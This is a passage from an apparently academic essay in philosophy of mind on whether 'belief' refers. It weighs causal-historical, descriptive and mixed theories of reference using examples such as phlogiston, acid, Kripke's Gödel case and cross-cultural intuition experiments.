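So infants may track beliefs in some settings, but the evidence is too mixed to support a theory of reference. The account could do without this evidence, because a child might first make contact with beliefs at two or three. In another of Zimmer's studies, 27-month-olds distinguished "know" from "think" and preferred the speaker who said "know". They may have been responding only to how certain the speaker was, but even that would connect the words to a difference between speakers' states of mind well before children pass the verbal test.

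### The state or its outward signs

Even where the evidence is good, a child may be responding to behaviour that usually accompanies a mental state rather than to the state itself. Michael and MacLeod call such behaviour a proxy. A baby who follows her father's gaze is responding to the movement of his eyes and head. If he stares at the window while thinking about his tax return, she will look at the window. If her concept refers to whatever triggers her response, it might refer to eye and head movements rather than to attention.

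Experiments with robots suggest that the outward signs of attention can be enough to direct an infant's gaze. The review *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* reports that infants aged 10 to 18 months follow the gaze of humanoid robots, which presumably don't attend to things as people do. But 12-month-olds expect an object to appear where a person is looking and not where a robot is looking, and in one study 17-month-olds followed a person's gaze more often than a robot's. So by the end of their first year, infants seem to learn more from a person's gaze than which way to look.

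Belief is again the harder case. A belief belongs to a particular person, so an infant who is tracking beliefs should not expect someone who has just arrived to share the mistake of someone who has just left. Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, changed the agent partway through a false-belief test and found that infants carried the first agent's belief over to the second. By nine months, infants don't carry goals and preferences over from one person to another in this way. The infants in this experiment therefore do not seem to have been tracking one person's belief.

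The third condition is supposed to get the child from the proxy to the state. If she assumes that something unobserved is causing the behaviour, she can refer to that cause, as doctors referred to the cause of polio when they could see only its symptoms. But this assumption is a small piece of theory, because a child who takes a frown and a raised voice to have a single hidden cause already has a crude description of that cause. The bodily response puts her in contact with many things, including a face, a sound and a state of mind, and the description is what picks out the state of mind.

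Michael and MacLeod also appeal to evolution to answer the complaint that causal theories make reference too easy. A scientist investigating something new may pick out the wrong cause because nothing has prepared her for it. Natural selection, however, has probably prepared infants to respond reliably to other people's mental states, or to proxies for them, and to attend to the behaviour most worth learning from. Even a response that now detects only a proxy may have evolved because the proxy was a good guide to the mental state.

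The words "or with their proxies" do not remove the original difficulty. For most of human history, turned heads and attention went together, so a response to turned heads would have been just as useful as a response to attention. A follower of Millikan could say that the function depends on why the response was useful, and that following a gaze was useful because the other person had noticed something. But it may have helped simply because there was a snake or some food in that direction. In that case, the response's function would be to track things worth looking at, and other people's eyes would be only a means of finding them.

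The appeal to evolution also assumes that there were mental states for these responses to track, and an eliminativist would deny this about belief. Michael and MacLeod don't claim to have refuted the eliminativist, and they leave it to later research to determine when a concept keeps its referent as a child's understanding changes.

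## Mixed views: which cause a term names, and when it names nothing

Someone who points at a tiger and says "tiger" is also pointing at a big cat, a mammal and an animal. On the causal-historical theory, the word applies to everything of the same kind as the sample, but the sample belongs to all of those kinds. The speaker's contact with the tiger doesn't explain why the word doesn't apply to cows. This is the qua problem, which Michael Devitt raised in 1981. "Qua" is Latin for "as", and the puzzle is whether the speaker names the animal as a tiger or as a mammal. The problem affects visible samples as well as hidden causes. A child who follows her father's gaze is in a similar position, because she is in contact with his eyes, his head and his attention.

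Pointing at more tigers doesn't settle whether "tiger" names a species or mammals in general, since every tiger is also a mammal. The speaker could point at a cow and say "not that", but then she already has some idea of which differences matter. *Causal theories of reference* argues that every act of naming relies on a general category, even when the category seems too obvious to mention. Parents naming a baby, for example, are naming a person, not her jaw or her family. For "tiger" the obvious category is species, but even that is inexact. Hensel notes in *Troubles with the Natural-Kind Approach* that biologists have more than twenty concepts of species, each of which leads to a different but legitimate way of classifying organisms.

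### Phlogiston and acid

A purely causal theory also makes it too easy for a word to refer. The standard example is phlogiston, the substance that burning things were once believed to give off. Chemists introduced the word to name the cause of burning, and thought that a candle in a sealed jar goes out when the air can absorb no more phlogiston. Later chemists found that burning takes oxygen out of the air instead, and that the candle goes out because it has used up the oxygen.

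Oxygen was helping to cause the flame every time a chemist pointed to a fire and spoke of phlogiston. If a word names the cause of the events that people introduced it to explain, "phlogiston" named oxygen, and those chemists were merely wrong about which way it moved. Michael and MacLeod raise this as a problem for causal theories, because scientists would not generally agree that "phlogiston" referred to oxygen.

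The same difficulty affects William Lycan's defence of belief, which holds that people could have been wrong about a great deal and still have been talking about beliefs. People once explained seizures by demons. A burst of abnormal electrical activity in the brain causes a seizure, and this activity was present whenever somebody blamed a demon for one. Hardly anyone would conclude that demons exist and are bursts of electrical activity. The behaviour that people explain by belief also has a cause, but if that were enough for "belief" to refer, it would be enough for "demon" too.

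"Acid" raises a different problem, because it has too many possible referents. Chemists define the word in three ways. In the 1880s Svante Arrhenius defined an acid as a substance that releases hydrogen ions in water. In 1923 Johannes Brønsted defined it as anything that gives up a proton, with or without water. In the same year Gilbert Lewis proposed that an acid is anything that accepts a pair of electrons, so boron trifluoride, which contains no hydrogen, counts as one. The sour, corrosive liquids that people first called acids fit no one of these definitions better than the others. Michael and MacLeod, who take the example from Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher, find it implausible that some particular causal relationship made the word always refer to just one of the three groups.

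### Adding a core description

Causal-descriptive theories respond by requiring a small amount of accurate description as well as causal contact. Michael and MacLeod attribute theories of this kind to Berent Enç (1976), Robert Nola (1980), Frederick Kroon (1985) and Stathis Psillos (1999). These theories differ in detail, but in outline a term refers to something only if it meets two conditions:

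1. It helped to cause the events that speakers were responding to when they grounded the term.
2. It fits the term's core description.

A purely causal theory has only the first condition, and a purely descriptive theory has only the second, with a longer description. On a mixed view, a term names nothing if no single thing meets both conditions, and it is ambiguous if several things do.

If the core description of "phlogiston" is "a substance that burning things contain and give off", oxygen meets the first condition but not the second. Carbon dioxide and water vapour do leave a burning log, but they are products of the fire and don't make things burn. When tin turns to powder in hot air, it gets heavier, so it has gained something. Nothing meets both conditions, so "phlogiston" is empty.

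This result depends on what the core contains. If the core were only "whatever determines how long a candle burns in a sealed jar", oxygen would fit it and phlogiston would exist. A causal-descriptive theory therefore needs a reason for choosing the narrower core, and Michael and MacLeod's summary suggests one. Scientists who lack a developed theory of something still suppose that a cause is at work and describe how it might produce what they observe. The word keeps its referent when the theory changes only if the parts of the description that scientists consider most crucial or productive carry over. These parts draw attention to particular phenomena, shape explanations and suggest hypotheses to test.

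By this standard, the release of phlogiston belongs in the core. The theory used it to explain why the candle went out, why charcoal left so little ash, and how charcoal turned ore into metal (by passing its phlogiston to the ore). Without that release, all three explanations fail.

Oxygen is a contrasting case, because chemists could drop a prominent mistake about it and go on talking about the same substance. Antoine Lavoisier formed its name from Greek words for "acid" and "producing" because he thought that every acid contained it. He was wrong, since hydrochloric acid contains none, but his explanation of burning did not depend on this idea. The idea therefore lay outside the core, even though it gave oxygen its name.

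The descriptive core of "acid" was probably something like "what makes these liquids sour and corrosive", which was too vague to decide between later definitions. A causal-descriptive theorist can accept that the word was ambiguous, but that this caused no problems until chemists needed to be more exact.

A core description also helps settle whether *song* names the same state as "anger", which causal contact alone left open. The islanders deny that someone is *song* if they decide that she is in the wrong, which suggests that justification belongs to the core of *song*. English speakers still call a person angry after deciding that she has no right to be, so justification does not belong to the core of "anger". If so, the two words have different referents, though the same psychological state may be present whenever people use either word correctly.

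### What "belief" might name

Suppose Anna hears a knock and walks to the door, and her father says, "She thinks someone is there." Scenes like this ground the word "think", and others ground "believe". The knock, Anna's ears and the muscles in her legs all help to cause what she does, but nobody would call any of them a belief. That leaves at least three serious candidates for the cause these words name.

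| Candidate | What it is in Anna's case | Who else shares her belief, if "belief" names this |
|---|---|---|
| A neural state | A pattern of activity or connections in her brain | Only those whose brains are in the same state |
| A functional state | Whatever in her the knock set off and that sent her to the door, given that she wanted to see who it was | Anyone with a state that does the same job, however their brain is built |
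| A disposition of the whole person | Her readiness to go to the door, to say that someone is there, and to be surprised if nobody is | Anyone who is ready to do roughly the same things, whatever is going on inside them |

All three are present in nearly every ordinary scene in which people learn the word, just as a mammal is present whenever a tiger is. Some philosophers would exclude the disposition because they think dispositions aren't causes. They might say that a stone breaks a window and the window's fragility only makes this possible. But Anna's father took no position on whether dispositions are causes when he used the word "thinks," so his use of it doesn't settle the matter.

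When someone's words and actions disagree, one candidate can be present without another. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, considers the statement that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid. A manager might sincerely agree with this but interrupt the cleaners and never learn their names. On what Schwitzgebel calls an intellectualist approach, the manager's agreement is enough, or nearly enough, for him to believe it. On a pragmatic approach, he does not fully believe it unless he also acts accordingly.

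Schwitzgebel prefers the pragmatic approach for the practical reason that it directs attention to what matters most when we think about belief. That may be a good reason to use the word this way from now on, but it is a weaker reason to think the word already had this meaning, because earlier speakers may have cared about other things. To apply a causal-descriptive theory, we need to know what was in the core when people grounded the word, and they have probably used "belief" for both sincere opinions and habits of action without having to choose between them.

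Alternatively, the manager may be in two different kinds of state. Tamar Gendler introduced the word "alief" for a more automatic state that can lead people to act against what they believe. *Against Alief* presents a dilemma for this proposal. If aliefs have the kind of content that a sentence can express, it is unclear how they differ from states that psychologists already recognise. If they are only associations between ideas, they cannot explain the behaviour they were meant to explain. But even if there are no aliefs, we still have to determine whether "belief" names what guides the manager's opinions, what guides his manners, or both.

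### Two cores for "belief"

These are two core descriptions that a causal-descriptive theorist might give for "belief":

- *Demanding core:* A belief is an internal state that perception helps to cause and that combines with desires to produce action. Each belief is a separate item, which a person can gain or lose by itself. The same item guides both what she says and what she does.
- *Modest core:* A belief is a state of a person that takes in how things are and guides what she does to get what she wants.

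The modest core is close to what the causal-historical theory already needed to pick out belief by its effects. The demanding core adds the assumptions that eliminativists have attacked with evidence about networks and speech. In the table, each finding is assumed, for the sake of argument, to be true of people.

| Finding | With the demanding core | With the modest core |
|---|---|---|
| Memory stores everything together, with no separate item for each belief | No beliefs | Beliefs exist |
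| One system guides speech and another guides other behaviour | No beliefs | Beliefs exist, perhaps of two kinds |
| Nothing in people takes in their surroundings and guides what they do | No beliefs | No beliefs |

The last finding is very unlikely, but its possibility shows that the modest core has some content. If someone on Mars were controlling human bodies remotely, like the robot cats Putnam imagined, the state that caused Anna to go to the door would not be a state of Anna.

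The modest core could not by itself determine what "belief" refers to, as a purely descriptive theory would require, because it also fits other states, such as the one that sets a person's grip as she reaches for a cup. The causal condition helps to exclude that state, because people ground "belief" in scenes where someone votes, apologises, or waits outside a closed shop, and the state that controls grip plays little part in most of these. This is an advantage of a mixed view, but not a decisive one, since people also say that someone reached for a cup because she believed it was hers.

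Once a theory of reference has a core, the total error in the folk theory no longer matters. The ten platitudes about belief had invented weights that added up to 30 points. The modest core contains only the first two, that seeing leads to believing and that people do what they believe will get them what they want. A state that fits these two and none of the others scores 8 out of 30. On Lewis's tolerant view, that is far too low for the state to be belief. On a causal-descriptive theory with the modest core, the state is belief, provided it was active when people grounded the word.

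The opposite can happen with the demanding core. Suppose a state fits every platitude except the seventh, which says that when someone draws a conclusion, some of her beliefs led to it and others played no part. The state scores 27 out of 30, which meets even the strict 90 percent standard. But if the demanding core includes the seventh platitude, and every part of the core is necessary, there are no beliefs. So whether "belief" is empty depends on which of the folk theory's errors fall in the core, and evidence that the theory is wrong about sleep or mental illness is irrelevant unless the core mentions them.

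On Lewis's definition, either all mental-state words refer or none do. A causal-descriptive theory can treat each word separately because each has its own core, so "pain" could refer even if "belief" did not. "Belief" and "desire" are harder to separate, because even the modest core of "belief" mentions what a person wants.

### What belongs in the core

One test is to remove an assumption and see which everyday explanations fail, as the explanations of the candle and the charcoal fail without the release of phlogiston. Most explanations that mention belief do not require each belief to be stored separately. A woman may still have taken her umbrella because she thought it would rain, even if her brain stores that information with everything else she knows. The explanations at risk are more specific, such as the claim that Inspector Clouseau reached his conclusion because of his belief about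 the train and not his belief about the hotel.

The assumption that one state guides both speech and action is a better candidate for the core. People constantly ask others what they think to predict what they will do, which would be pointless if the answers were unrelated to their behaviour. But this practice requires only that words and actions usually agree, and two separate systems could produce that agreement by drawing on the same evidence. So even this test doesn't clearly favour the demanding core.

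Another test is to see when people withdraw the word, as the islanders do with *song*. Many English speakers would say the manager doesn't really believe in respecting the poor, while others would say he believes in it but fails to live up to it. If both answers sound natural, ordinary usage doesn't settle whether the link between speech and action is in the core, and there may be nothing more to find out, as Papineau suggests for such borderline assumptions.

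The definition people give for a term is not always a reliable guide to what it names. *Causal theories of reference* recounts a dispute about the word "solid". The physicist Arthur Eddington claimed that desks are not really solid, because physics has shown that they are mostly empty space. The philosopher Susan Stebbing replied that "solid" is our word for a way in which a plank resembles a block of marble and differs from a sponge, so desks are solid. Eddington relied on a definition that many people would accept, something like "completely filled with matter", while Stebbing relied on the things people call solid. The description decided the case of witches, but most people would probably side with Stebbing about desks. We could also split "solid" into two words, one for each meaning.

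"Belief" might resemble "solid" in this respect. A person who defines a belief as a sentence in the head might learn that there are no sentences in anyone's head and still say that her friend believes the bus is late. If so, her definition was never part of the core.

Every property in the core may also have exceptions. Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2023) observe that whatever feature a theorist picks as the mark of belief, some states that seem to be beliefs lack it. A belief about prime numbers, for example, does not come from perception, and some beliefs hardly affect what a person does. A theorist can say that these are not really beliefs, or she can require a belief to have most of the core properties rather than all. If she takes the second option, she is again counting platitudes, as Lewis did, though fewer of them.

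### Moving the core

If nobody has settled what is in the core, defenders of belief can remove whatever the evidence refutes. This is Hensel's complaint about what he calls the Lycan–Stich argument. It takes its name from Lycan's reply to eliminativism and from Stich's later work, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. "Belief" is a natural-kind term, which means that it names a category in nature, as "gold" does.
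2. A theory can be wrong about a natural kind, even about its key features, while its word for that kind still picks out whatever really belongs to it.
3. Natural kinds are divisions in the causal structure of the world that don't depend on what anyone thinks.
4. So "belief" probably refers, and beliefs exist.

As it stands, the argument applies equally to "phlogiston," which names nothing. Chemists also intended that term to name a natural kind, and their theory was also wrong about its key features. To reach the conclusion about belief but not about phlogiston, a defender has to say what is essential to the idea of belief and add that some real kind fits it.

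Hensel thinks that defenders of belief avoid doing this. When Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that networks like theirs leave no room for separate beliefs, John Heil replied that it was "scarcely obvious" that ordinary talk of beliefs requires them to be separate. A more recent exchange follows the same pattern. J. Christopher Jenson's *The Belief Illusion* (2015) offers a new argument for removing belief from cognitive science. By Hensel's account, Jenson argues that for a concept of belief to be scientifically useful, a single state must guide both what a person says and what she does, and most of her beliefs must be consistent with one another. Jenson finds it implausible, given the evidence, that any internal state has both features.

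Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold instead that the mind stores beliefs in many separate places. In an example of Hensel's, a man may have one stored belief that Marty loves cheesecake and another that Marty hates it, and either may guide him, depending on the situation. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum were answering Schwitzgebel, but one could make the same reply to Jenson, that the two features he requires belong to a false theory of belief, not to belief itself.

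Each of these replies may be right, but Hensel objects that together they make the claim that beliefs exist too weak to be worth disputing. He points out that Paul Churchland, the best-known eliminativist, has always accepted that the brain represents the world. If any such representation counts as a belief, Churchland already accepts that beliefs exist. Hensel makes a related complaint about Krzysztof Posłajko, who describes a belief as any internal, causally active state with propositional content, a description nearly everyone who accepts beliefs could agree on. (Posłajko's own view, as Horowitz reports in *Posłajko on Belief Similarities and Belief Causation*, is that beliefs exist but are not a natural kind.) Hensel asks why anyone should care whether there are beliefs in this sense, since they are compatible with theories of mind that contradict most of common sense.

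Richard Kirwan made a similar move in the 1780s when he identified phlogiston with inflammable air, the gas now called hydrogen. Hydrogen exists, so on his definition phlogiston does too. But neither tin nor the carbon in charcoal contains hydrogen, and phlogiston defined this way could not explain most of what the theory was supposed to explain.

Hensel's remedy is to judge "belief" together with the generalisations in which it occurs. He quotes Jerry Fodor's definition of realism about such states, which requires them to cause behaviour in ways that roughly fit the generalisations of common-sense psychology. On this definition, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are not defending the beliefs that Churchland denied. Hensel admits that there is no agreed list of these generalisations, so he proposes to rely on the considered opinions of philosophers and psychologists. But these experts disagree,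 and they may attribute commitments to ordinary people who don't have them, as may have happened with separate storage.

His criticism is strongest against someone who decides what is essential only after seeing the evidence. A causal-descriptive theorist can avoid that by basing the core on how people already explain behaviour and when they withdraw the word. The modest core fits both fairly well. It is also less trivial than Hensel's question implies, since we would be surprised to learn that nothing in people takes in their surroundings and guides what they do. But it gives no reason to think that beliefs are separate items, that they are mostly consistent, or that people know which ones they have.

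According to Michael and MacLeod, Maurice Schouten and Huib Looren de Jong hold in *Defusing Eliminative Materialism* (1998) that neither a purely causal nor a purely descriptive theory adequately explains what intentional terms refer to. The phlogiston example supports them because it shows that causal contact alone makes reference too easy, and the Gödel example because it shows that a description alone can pick out the wrong thing. Their view leaves room for a mixed theory, but we can use it to answer the eliminativist only if there is a fact about what the core contains.

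If no single kind of state fits the word "belief", the word may turn out to be more like "acid", which chemists still use despite having three definitions of it, than like "phlogiston", which names nothing. Scientists might find that one kind of state guides what people say and another guides what they do, and give each its own name. Some philosophers describe proposals to break up a category in this way as eliminativist. *What Eliminative Materialism Isn’t* (2021) argues that this label is a mistake and calls such proposals "category dissolution". The distinction matters here because a word that covers two kinds of state still names something.

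## The sceptical view: that no theory of reference settles what exists

William Lycan and the eliminativists could agree on every fact about the brain and still disagree about whether beliefs exist, because a state such as K, which fits only half of the platitudes, can be belief on a causal-historical theory of reference but not on a descriptive one. It seems, then, that we only need to find out which theory of reference is true to settle who is right.

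Stephen Stich once thought so too. His case against belief had relied on a descriptive theory, and Lycan's reply convinced him that he had to defend that theory. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), he explains that while trying to do so he came to reject his own argument, because he no longer thought a theory of reference could settle what exists. Cohnitz's *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?* (2007) traces this change of mind in detail and argues that it was a mistake.

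In what Mallon and colleagues call an argument from reference, a philosopher starts with a theory of reference, infers from it that some word refers or does not refer, and then draws a conclusion about what exists or what people can know. They find such arguments in debates about belief, race, scientific progress and moral knowledge. Sceptics doubt that anyone has good evidence for the starting theory of reference. Some also deny that any conclusion about beliefs follows from a conclusion about the word "belief".

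### Who is John talking about?

Philosophers usually test a theory of reference by describing a case and asking what a word refers to in it. They call the answers intuitions, meaning judgments people make without working them out from a theory. Kripke's Gödel case, for example, turned many philosophers against descriptive theories. One justification for the method is that speakers have a tacit theory of reference, much as they have a tacit grammar, and that their intuitions reveal it.

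Stich tried the method on words from seriously mistaken theories, which are the ones that matter to eliminativism. He told people what Democritus said about atoms, or Mendel about genes, and what modern science says, then asked whether the earlier thinker and modern scientists were referring to the same things. After about a hundred responses, he found so little agreement that he dropped the project. This was only a pilot study, and people may have disagreed about how wrong Democritus was rather than about reference. But his questions were closer to the dispute about belief than those in the much better known experiment that followed.

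Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style*, compared students at Rutgers University in New Jersey with students at the University of Hong Kong, which teaches in English. Earlier research suggested that East Asians rely more on similarity when classifying things and Westerners more on causes. If this extended to names, Westerners would be more likely to share Kripke's intuitions.

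One story closely followed Kripke's Gödel case. John knows Gödel only as the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but the proof was Schmidt's, and Gödel took the manuscript and claimed the credit. When John uses the name "Gödel", is he talking about the person who made the discovery or the person who took the manuscript? The first answer fits a descriptive theory and the second a causal-historical one. Another story had the same structure but used Chinese names. Two more resembled Kripke's example of Jonah, in which the description fits nobody.

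Participants scored one point for each causal-historical answer, so they could score up to two points on each pair of stories. These were the average scores:

| Stories | Western students | Chinese students |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel: the description fits somebody else | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| Jonah: the description fits nobody | 1.23 | 1.32 |

In the Gödel stories, Western students gave the causal-historical answer about 57 percent of the time and Chinese students about 32 percent. Disagreement within each group is equally a problem for anyone who relies on intuitions. Mallon and colleagues report that as many as 45 percent of the Americans gave the descriptive answer to one story, and over 30 percent of the Chinese students sometimes gave the causal-historical answer.

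The Jonah stories have received less attention, but they are more like the case of belief. The two groups' answers to these stories did not differ significantly, and most answers in both groups were causal-historical. This seems to support Lycan, although Machery and colleagues suggest that participants may have found it uncharitable to say that a speaker was talking about nobody. If so, their answers are better evidence of how people interpret one another than of what names refer to.

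Critics blamed the wording of the Gödel question. Martí argued that it asks participants how they think names work, which may not match how they use names. Max Deutsch pointed out that "talking about" could mean either the person John has in mind or the person the name stands for. Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood thought some participants might be answering from John's point of view and others from that of the narrator, who knows about Schmidt. Barry Lam objected that the students in Hong Kong had not read the stories in Cantonese.

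Pinder (2017), in *The Explication Defence of Arguments from Reference*, surveys these objections and judges the original finding reasonably robust, because revised versions of the experiment produced similar differences. In one version that made the point of view explicit, Western participants tended to give Kripke's answer, while most East Asian participants still gave the opposite one. Other attempts to replicate the finding have failed, so it is unclear how general the difference is.

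Another way to avoid the problem with the wording is to ask whether a sentence is true. *What is in a name* (2018) used this method with 40 English-speaking children in the United States and 30 Mandarin-speaking children in China, with an average age of just over seven. The two groups already differed in the way adults do, so later education is unlikely to be the cause.

Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, think that experimenters should study how people use names instead of asking for their intuitions. They prompted participants to produce sentences, and report that the results count "decisively" against classical descriptive theories of names. If people use names as Kripke predicts, it matters less that they disagree when asked about reference.

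But choosing Gödel over Schmidt does not necessarily support the causal-historical theory, because Gödel also fits the description "the man people credit with the proof". Kripke, however, rejected such descriptions as circular. In *Social facts, circularity and causal-historical connections in experimental semantics*, D'Agruma (2024) criticises Ding and Liu's (2022) analysis of the descriptions in the Gödel case.

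### From names to kinds of state

"Belief" and "anger" are more like words for kinds than like "Gödel", which names one man. In *Concept Possession, Experimental Semantics, and Hybrid Theories of Reference*, James Genone and Tania Lombrozo (2012) extended the experiments to words for kinds. People again disagreed with one another, and the same person's answers might fit the descriptive theory in one case and the causal-historical theory in another. This makes it hard to sort people into two groups, but a mixed view, on which both the description and the causal contact matter, could explain it.

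Alternatively, a single word may have two readings. Shaun Nichols, Ángel Pinillos and Ron Mallon explore this possibility for kind terms in *Ambiguous Reference* (2016). Philip Kitcher had already proposed something similar for chemists who accepted the phlogiston theory. They used "dephlogisticated air" to mean air from which phlogiston had been removed, and nothing fits that description. But Kitcher thinks that when they reported that dephlogisticated air supports combustion better than ordinary air, they were referring to the oxygen in their jars, and what they said was true.

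If "belief" works like this, the eliminativist and Lycan could each be right about some of its uses. "There are no beliefs" might be true when people are discussing whether anything fits the folk theory, and "her belief made her go to the door" might be true when they are talking about whatever state caused her to go.

None of these studies tested mental-state words. Mallon and colleagues imagine one group with descriptive intuitions about "belief" and another with causal-historical intuitions, but did not test whether such groups exist. Pinder accepts only for the sake of argument that findings about names carry over to words like "belief". He adds that the experiments on kind terms he knew of had not compared cultures. It would therefore be rash to infer from the Gödel results how English speakers use "belief", or how the people of Ifaluk use *song*.

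In a more direct test, researchers would tell participants that scientists had found state K, explain which platitudes about belief it fits, and ask whether people have beliefs. The answers might still depend on the wording, because someone who hesitates to say that beliefs exist might readily agree that people who spoke of beliefs had been talking about K.

### If people's intuitions really do differ

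Mallon and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, but they argue that if intuitions do vary in this way, no argument from reference succeeds. A philosopher who responds by giving up the search for a theory of reference has nothing to base such an argument on. She could instead choose a theory because she likes its consequences. Some philosophers of science favour the causal-historical theory partly because it allows scientists with very different theories to be talking about the same things. But if she chooses a theory because it allows beliefs to exist, she can't then use it to show that beliefs exist.

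Another response is to accept that the same word refers in different ways for different people. Suppose Ruth has descriptive intuitions about "belief", Sam has causal-historical ones, and the folk theory is badly wrong. When Ruth says "There are no beliefs" and Sam says "There are beliefs", both statements are true. Ruth and Sam do not contradict each other, just as a caller in New York who says "It's noon" does not contradict a friend in Paris who says "It's not noon".

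The callers know that they are in different cities, but Ruth and Sam, who may share a language, a culture and a university department, cannot easily discover that their intuitions differ. Finding out would require testing both on a great many cases, including cases about how well a description must fit. Their stated views are a poor guide. Almost every philosopher accepted a descriptive theory until Kripke presented his examples, and many then found that their own intuitions contradicted it. Mallon and colleagues conclude that if reference varied in this way, nobody would know when two people were disagreeing and when they were talking past each other. They find this absurd and reject the view that leads to it.

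The absurdity is less widespread than they suggest. Ruth and Sam refer to different things only if the thing that best fits a word's description differs from the thing speakers attached the word to. For "cat" and "Nairobi" these are the same, so Ruth and Sam can still argue about cats. They would talk past each other about belief only if the folk theory of belief were badly wrong, which is exactly when someone might want a theory of reference to settle whether beliefs exist.

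Mallon and colleagues raise a more damaging objection by comparing intuitions about reference with judgments about grammar. Linguists can treat speakers' judgments as evidence about grammar because people who make different judgments usually speak different languages or dialects. But two classmates who disagree about Gödel do not seem to speak different dialects, so their intuitions may have causes unrelated to reference.

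Devitt replies that the intuitions of philosophers and linguists should count for more, because they have better theories and more practice. But experts disagree too. Machery found that philosophers of language and semanticists favoured causal-historical answers more than other highly educated people did. Historical linguists, sociolinguists and discourse analysts seemed to lean the other way, although that difference was not statistically significant.

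Experts could be wrong about reference even if they all agreed. Slezak, in *Philosophers, Autistics & Three Year-Olds*, compares intuitions about reference to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. He suspects that readers of philosophers' thought experiments unwittingly take the viewpoint of an all-knowing narrator, since they know about Schmidt while John does not. We can check the lines with a ruler, but nobody has found an equally independent way to measure reference.

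Some defenders of Kripke say he never needed the Gödel case, since most people can refer to Cicero without a description that singles him out. This is good evidence against a descriptive theory of names, but it is harder to apply to emotions. Most adults believe much more about anger than about Cicero, so they do have a description of it, though it may be wrong.

### Choosing what "belief" will refer to

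Pinder notes that it would be strange if a survey about Gödel could help establish whether people have beliefs. Churchland's conclusion was about human psychology, so the reasons for accepting his theory of reference should have something to do with psychology too. Pinder proposes treating the theory as a choice. He relies on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method of explication, which replaces an imprecise everyday concept with a more exact one for use in theorising.

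Until 2006, astronomers had nine standard examples of planets and no agreed definition. The International Astronomical Union then defined a planet as something that orbits a star, is massive enough for gravity to make it round but not to start fusion, and has cleared its orbit of debris. Pluto failed the last condition. The astronomers didn't need to ask the public what "planet" referred to, because they were deciding how to use the word from then on. As part of that decision, they could stipulate that the new concept applied to whatever fitted the definition.

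For Carnap, a good explication is similar enough to the old concept, precise, fruitful (meaning useful for stating generalisations) and, less importantly, simple. Pinder thinks that Churchland could propose a new concept of belief that meets these standards and applies to whatever comes close enough to fitting the laws of folk psychology. A descriptive theory would then be true of the new concept by stipulation. If folk psychology is radically false, nothing falls under the concept, and psychologists who adopt it should say that there are no beliefs.

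Churchland could not get this result just by announcing a new use of "belief", because nobody else would have a reason to follow him. A good explication provides such a reason. A rival explication might allow that beliefs do exist, but Pinder replies on Churchland's behalf that the rival concept would not meet Carnap's standards. If it supported explanations quite unlike the everyday ones, it would be too different from belief, and if it supported none, it would not be fruitful.

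This reply works only if everyday explanations all fail. A concept based on the modest core description of belief supports the explanation that Anna went to the door because she thought someone was there, and it applies to something even if her memory doesn't store each belief separately. It is also closer to ordinary usage than Churchland's concept of belief, which might keep none of the original examples, whereas the new definition of "planet" kept eight of the original nine.

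Pinder argues that a concept can be fruitful even if nothing turns out to fall under it, as may happen with the strings of theoretical physics. That is a good reason to keep a concept while its theory is still in doubt, but not once researchers have concluded that the theory is radically false. In his earlier paper, he also notes that the more exact a description is, the more likely it is that nothing fits it. He suggests that a concept should be only as precise as current knowledge allows, which counts against building disputed claims about memory into a definition of belief.

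Explication answers the complaint that nobody is entitled to assume a theory of reference, at least for the new concept, but it does so by changing the question. A man who wonders whether his wife believes his story is using the ordinary word, and he would not learn that she doesn't believe him if psychologists stopped using "belief" in that sense.

### From the word to the state

Stich's other doubt began with an argument that he soon gave up. Words stand in many relations to things. "Belief", for example, stands in one relation to whatever fits the folk theory and in another to whatever caused people to use the word. Stich thought it was a historical accident that people treat one of these relations as reference. If so, it is not very interesting whether "belief" refers to anything or whether there are beliefs.

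John Searle and Christopher Gauker persuaded him that something was wrong with this. The same reasoning would make it uninteresting whether there are black holes. It is an important question in physics, and physicists don't have to wait for a theory of reference to answer it. Stich came to think that the trouble lay in the step from words to things. Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, set out that step for the eliminativist as follows, in slightly simpler words:

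1. "Belief" does not refer to anything.
2. Something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it.
3. So there are no beliefs.

The second line implies that "belief" refers to something if and only if there are beliefs. Lycan uses the same line to argue in the other direction. If "belief" refers to some information-bearing state inside people, then that state is a belief, and so beliefs exist.

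Bishop and Stich accept the bridge and agree that no relation could be reference without it. Their objection is that each side puts its own theory of reference into the first line and then takes the second for granted. Replacing "refers" with what each theory takes reference to be makes this easier to see:

- *Descriptive bridge:* Something is a belief if and only if it comes close enough to fitting the folk theory of belief.
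- *Causal-historical bridge:* Something is a belief if and only if it belongs to the kind that people's use of "belief" traces back to.

Suppose K fits too little of the folk theory but was causally involved when people used the word "belief". K is then a belief according to the causal-historical bridge principle but not according to the descriptive one. At most one of these principles can be true, and neither is obvious. Bishop and Stich knew of nobody who had tried to defend either principle, and had no idea how such a defence would begin.

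The bridge is trivial only on a deflationary view, on which all there is to know about reference is that "pig" refers to pigs, "belief" refers to beliefs, and so on. But a deflationist can establish the argument's first line only by showing that there are no beliefs, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

Cohnitz replies that no premise is missing, because each theory of reference already implies its own link between reference and existence. He argues that "beliefs exist" means, on a descriptive theory, that something satisfies the description speakers associate with "belief" and, on the causal-historical theory, that the right causal chain connects the word to something. In each case, this is also what it takes for the word to refer. The link would fail only on a theory that made some unusual claim, such as that "Pegasus" refers to a winged horse that doesn't exist.

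This can't be quite right as an account of what existence claims mean. There were dinosaurs long before any causal chain connected them to the word "dinosaur", and people could have had beliefs without having a word for them. But Cohnitz doesn't need the claim about meaning. As English speakers use the sentence "There are beliefs", it is true if and only if "belief" applies to something, and also if and only if there are beliefs. These two equivalences together give us the bridge, no matter what makes a word apply to something.

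Bishop and Stich could still deny that the relation Lycan describes is the one that makes sentences about belief true or false, but they would then be denying that his theory of reference is correct. Cohnitz therefore seems right that no further gap separates a true theory of reference from a conclusion about what exists, although it is difficult to show that the theory is true.

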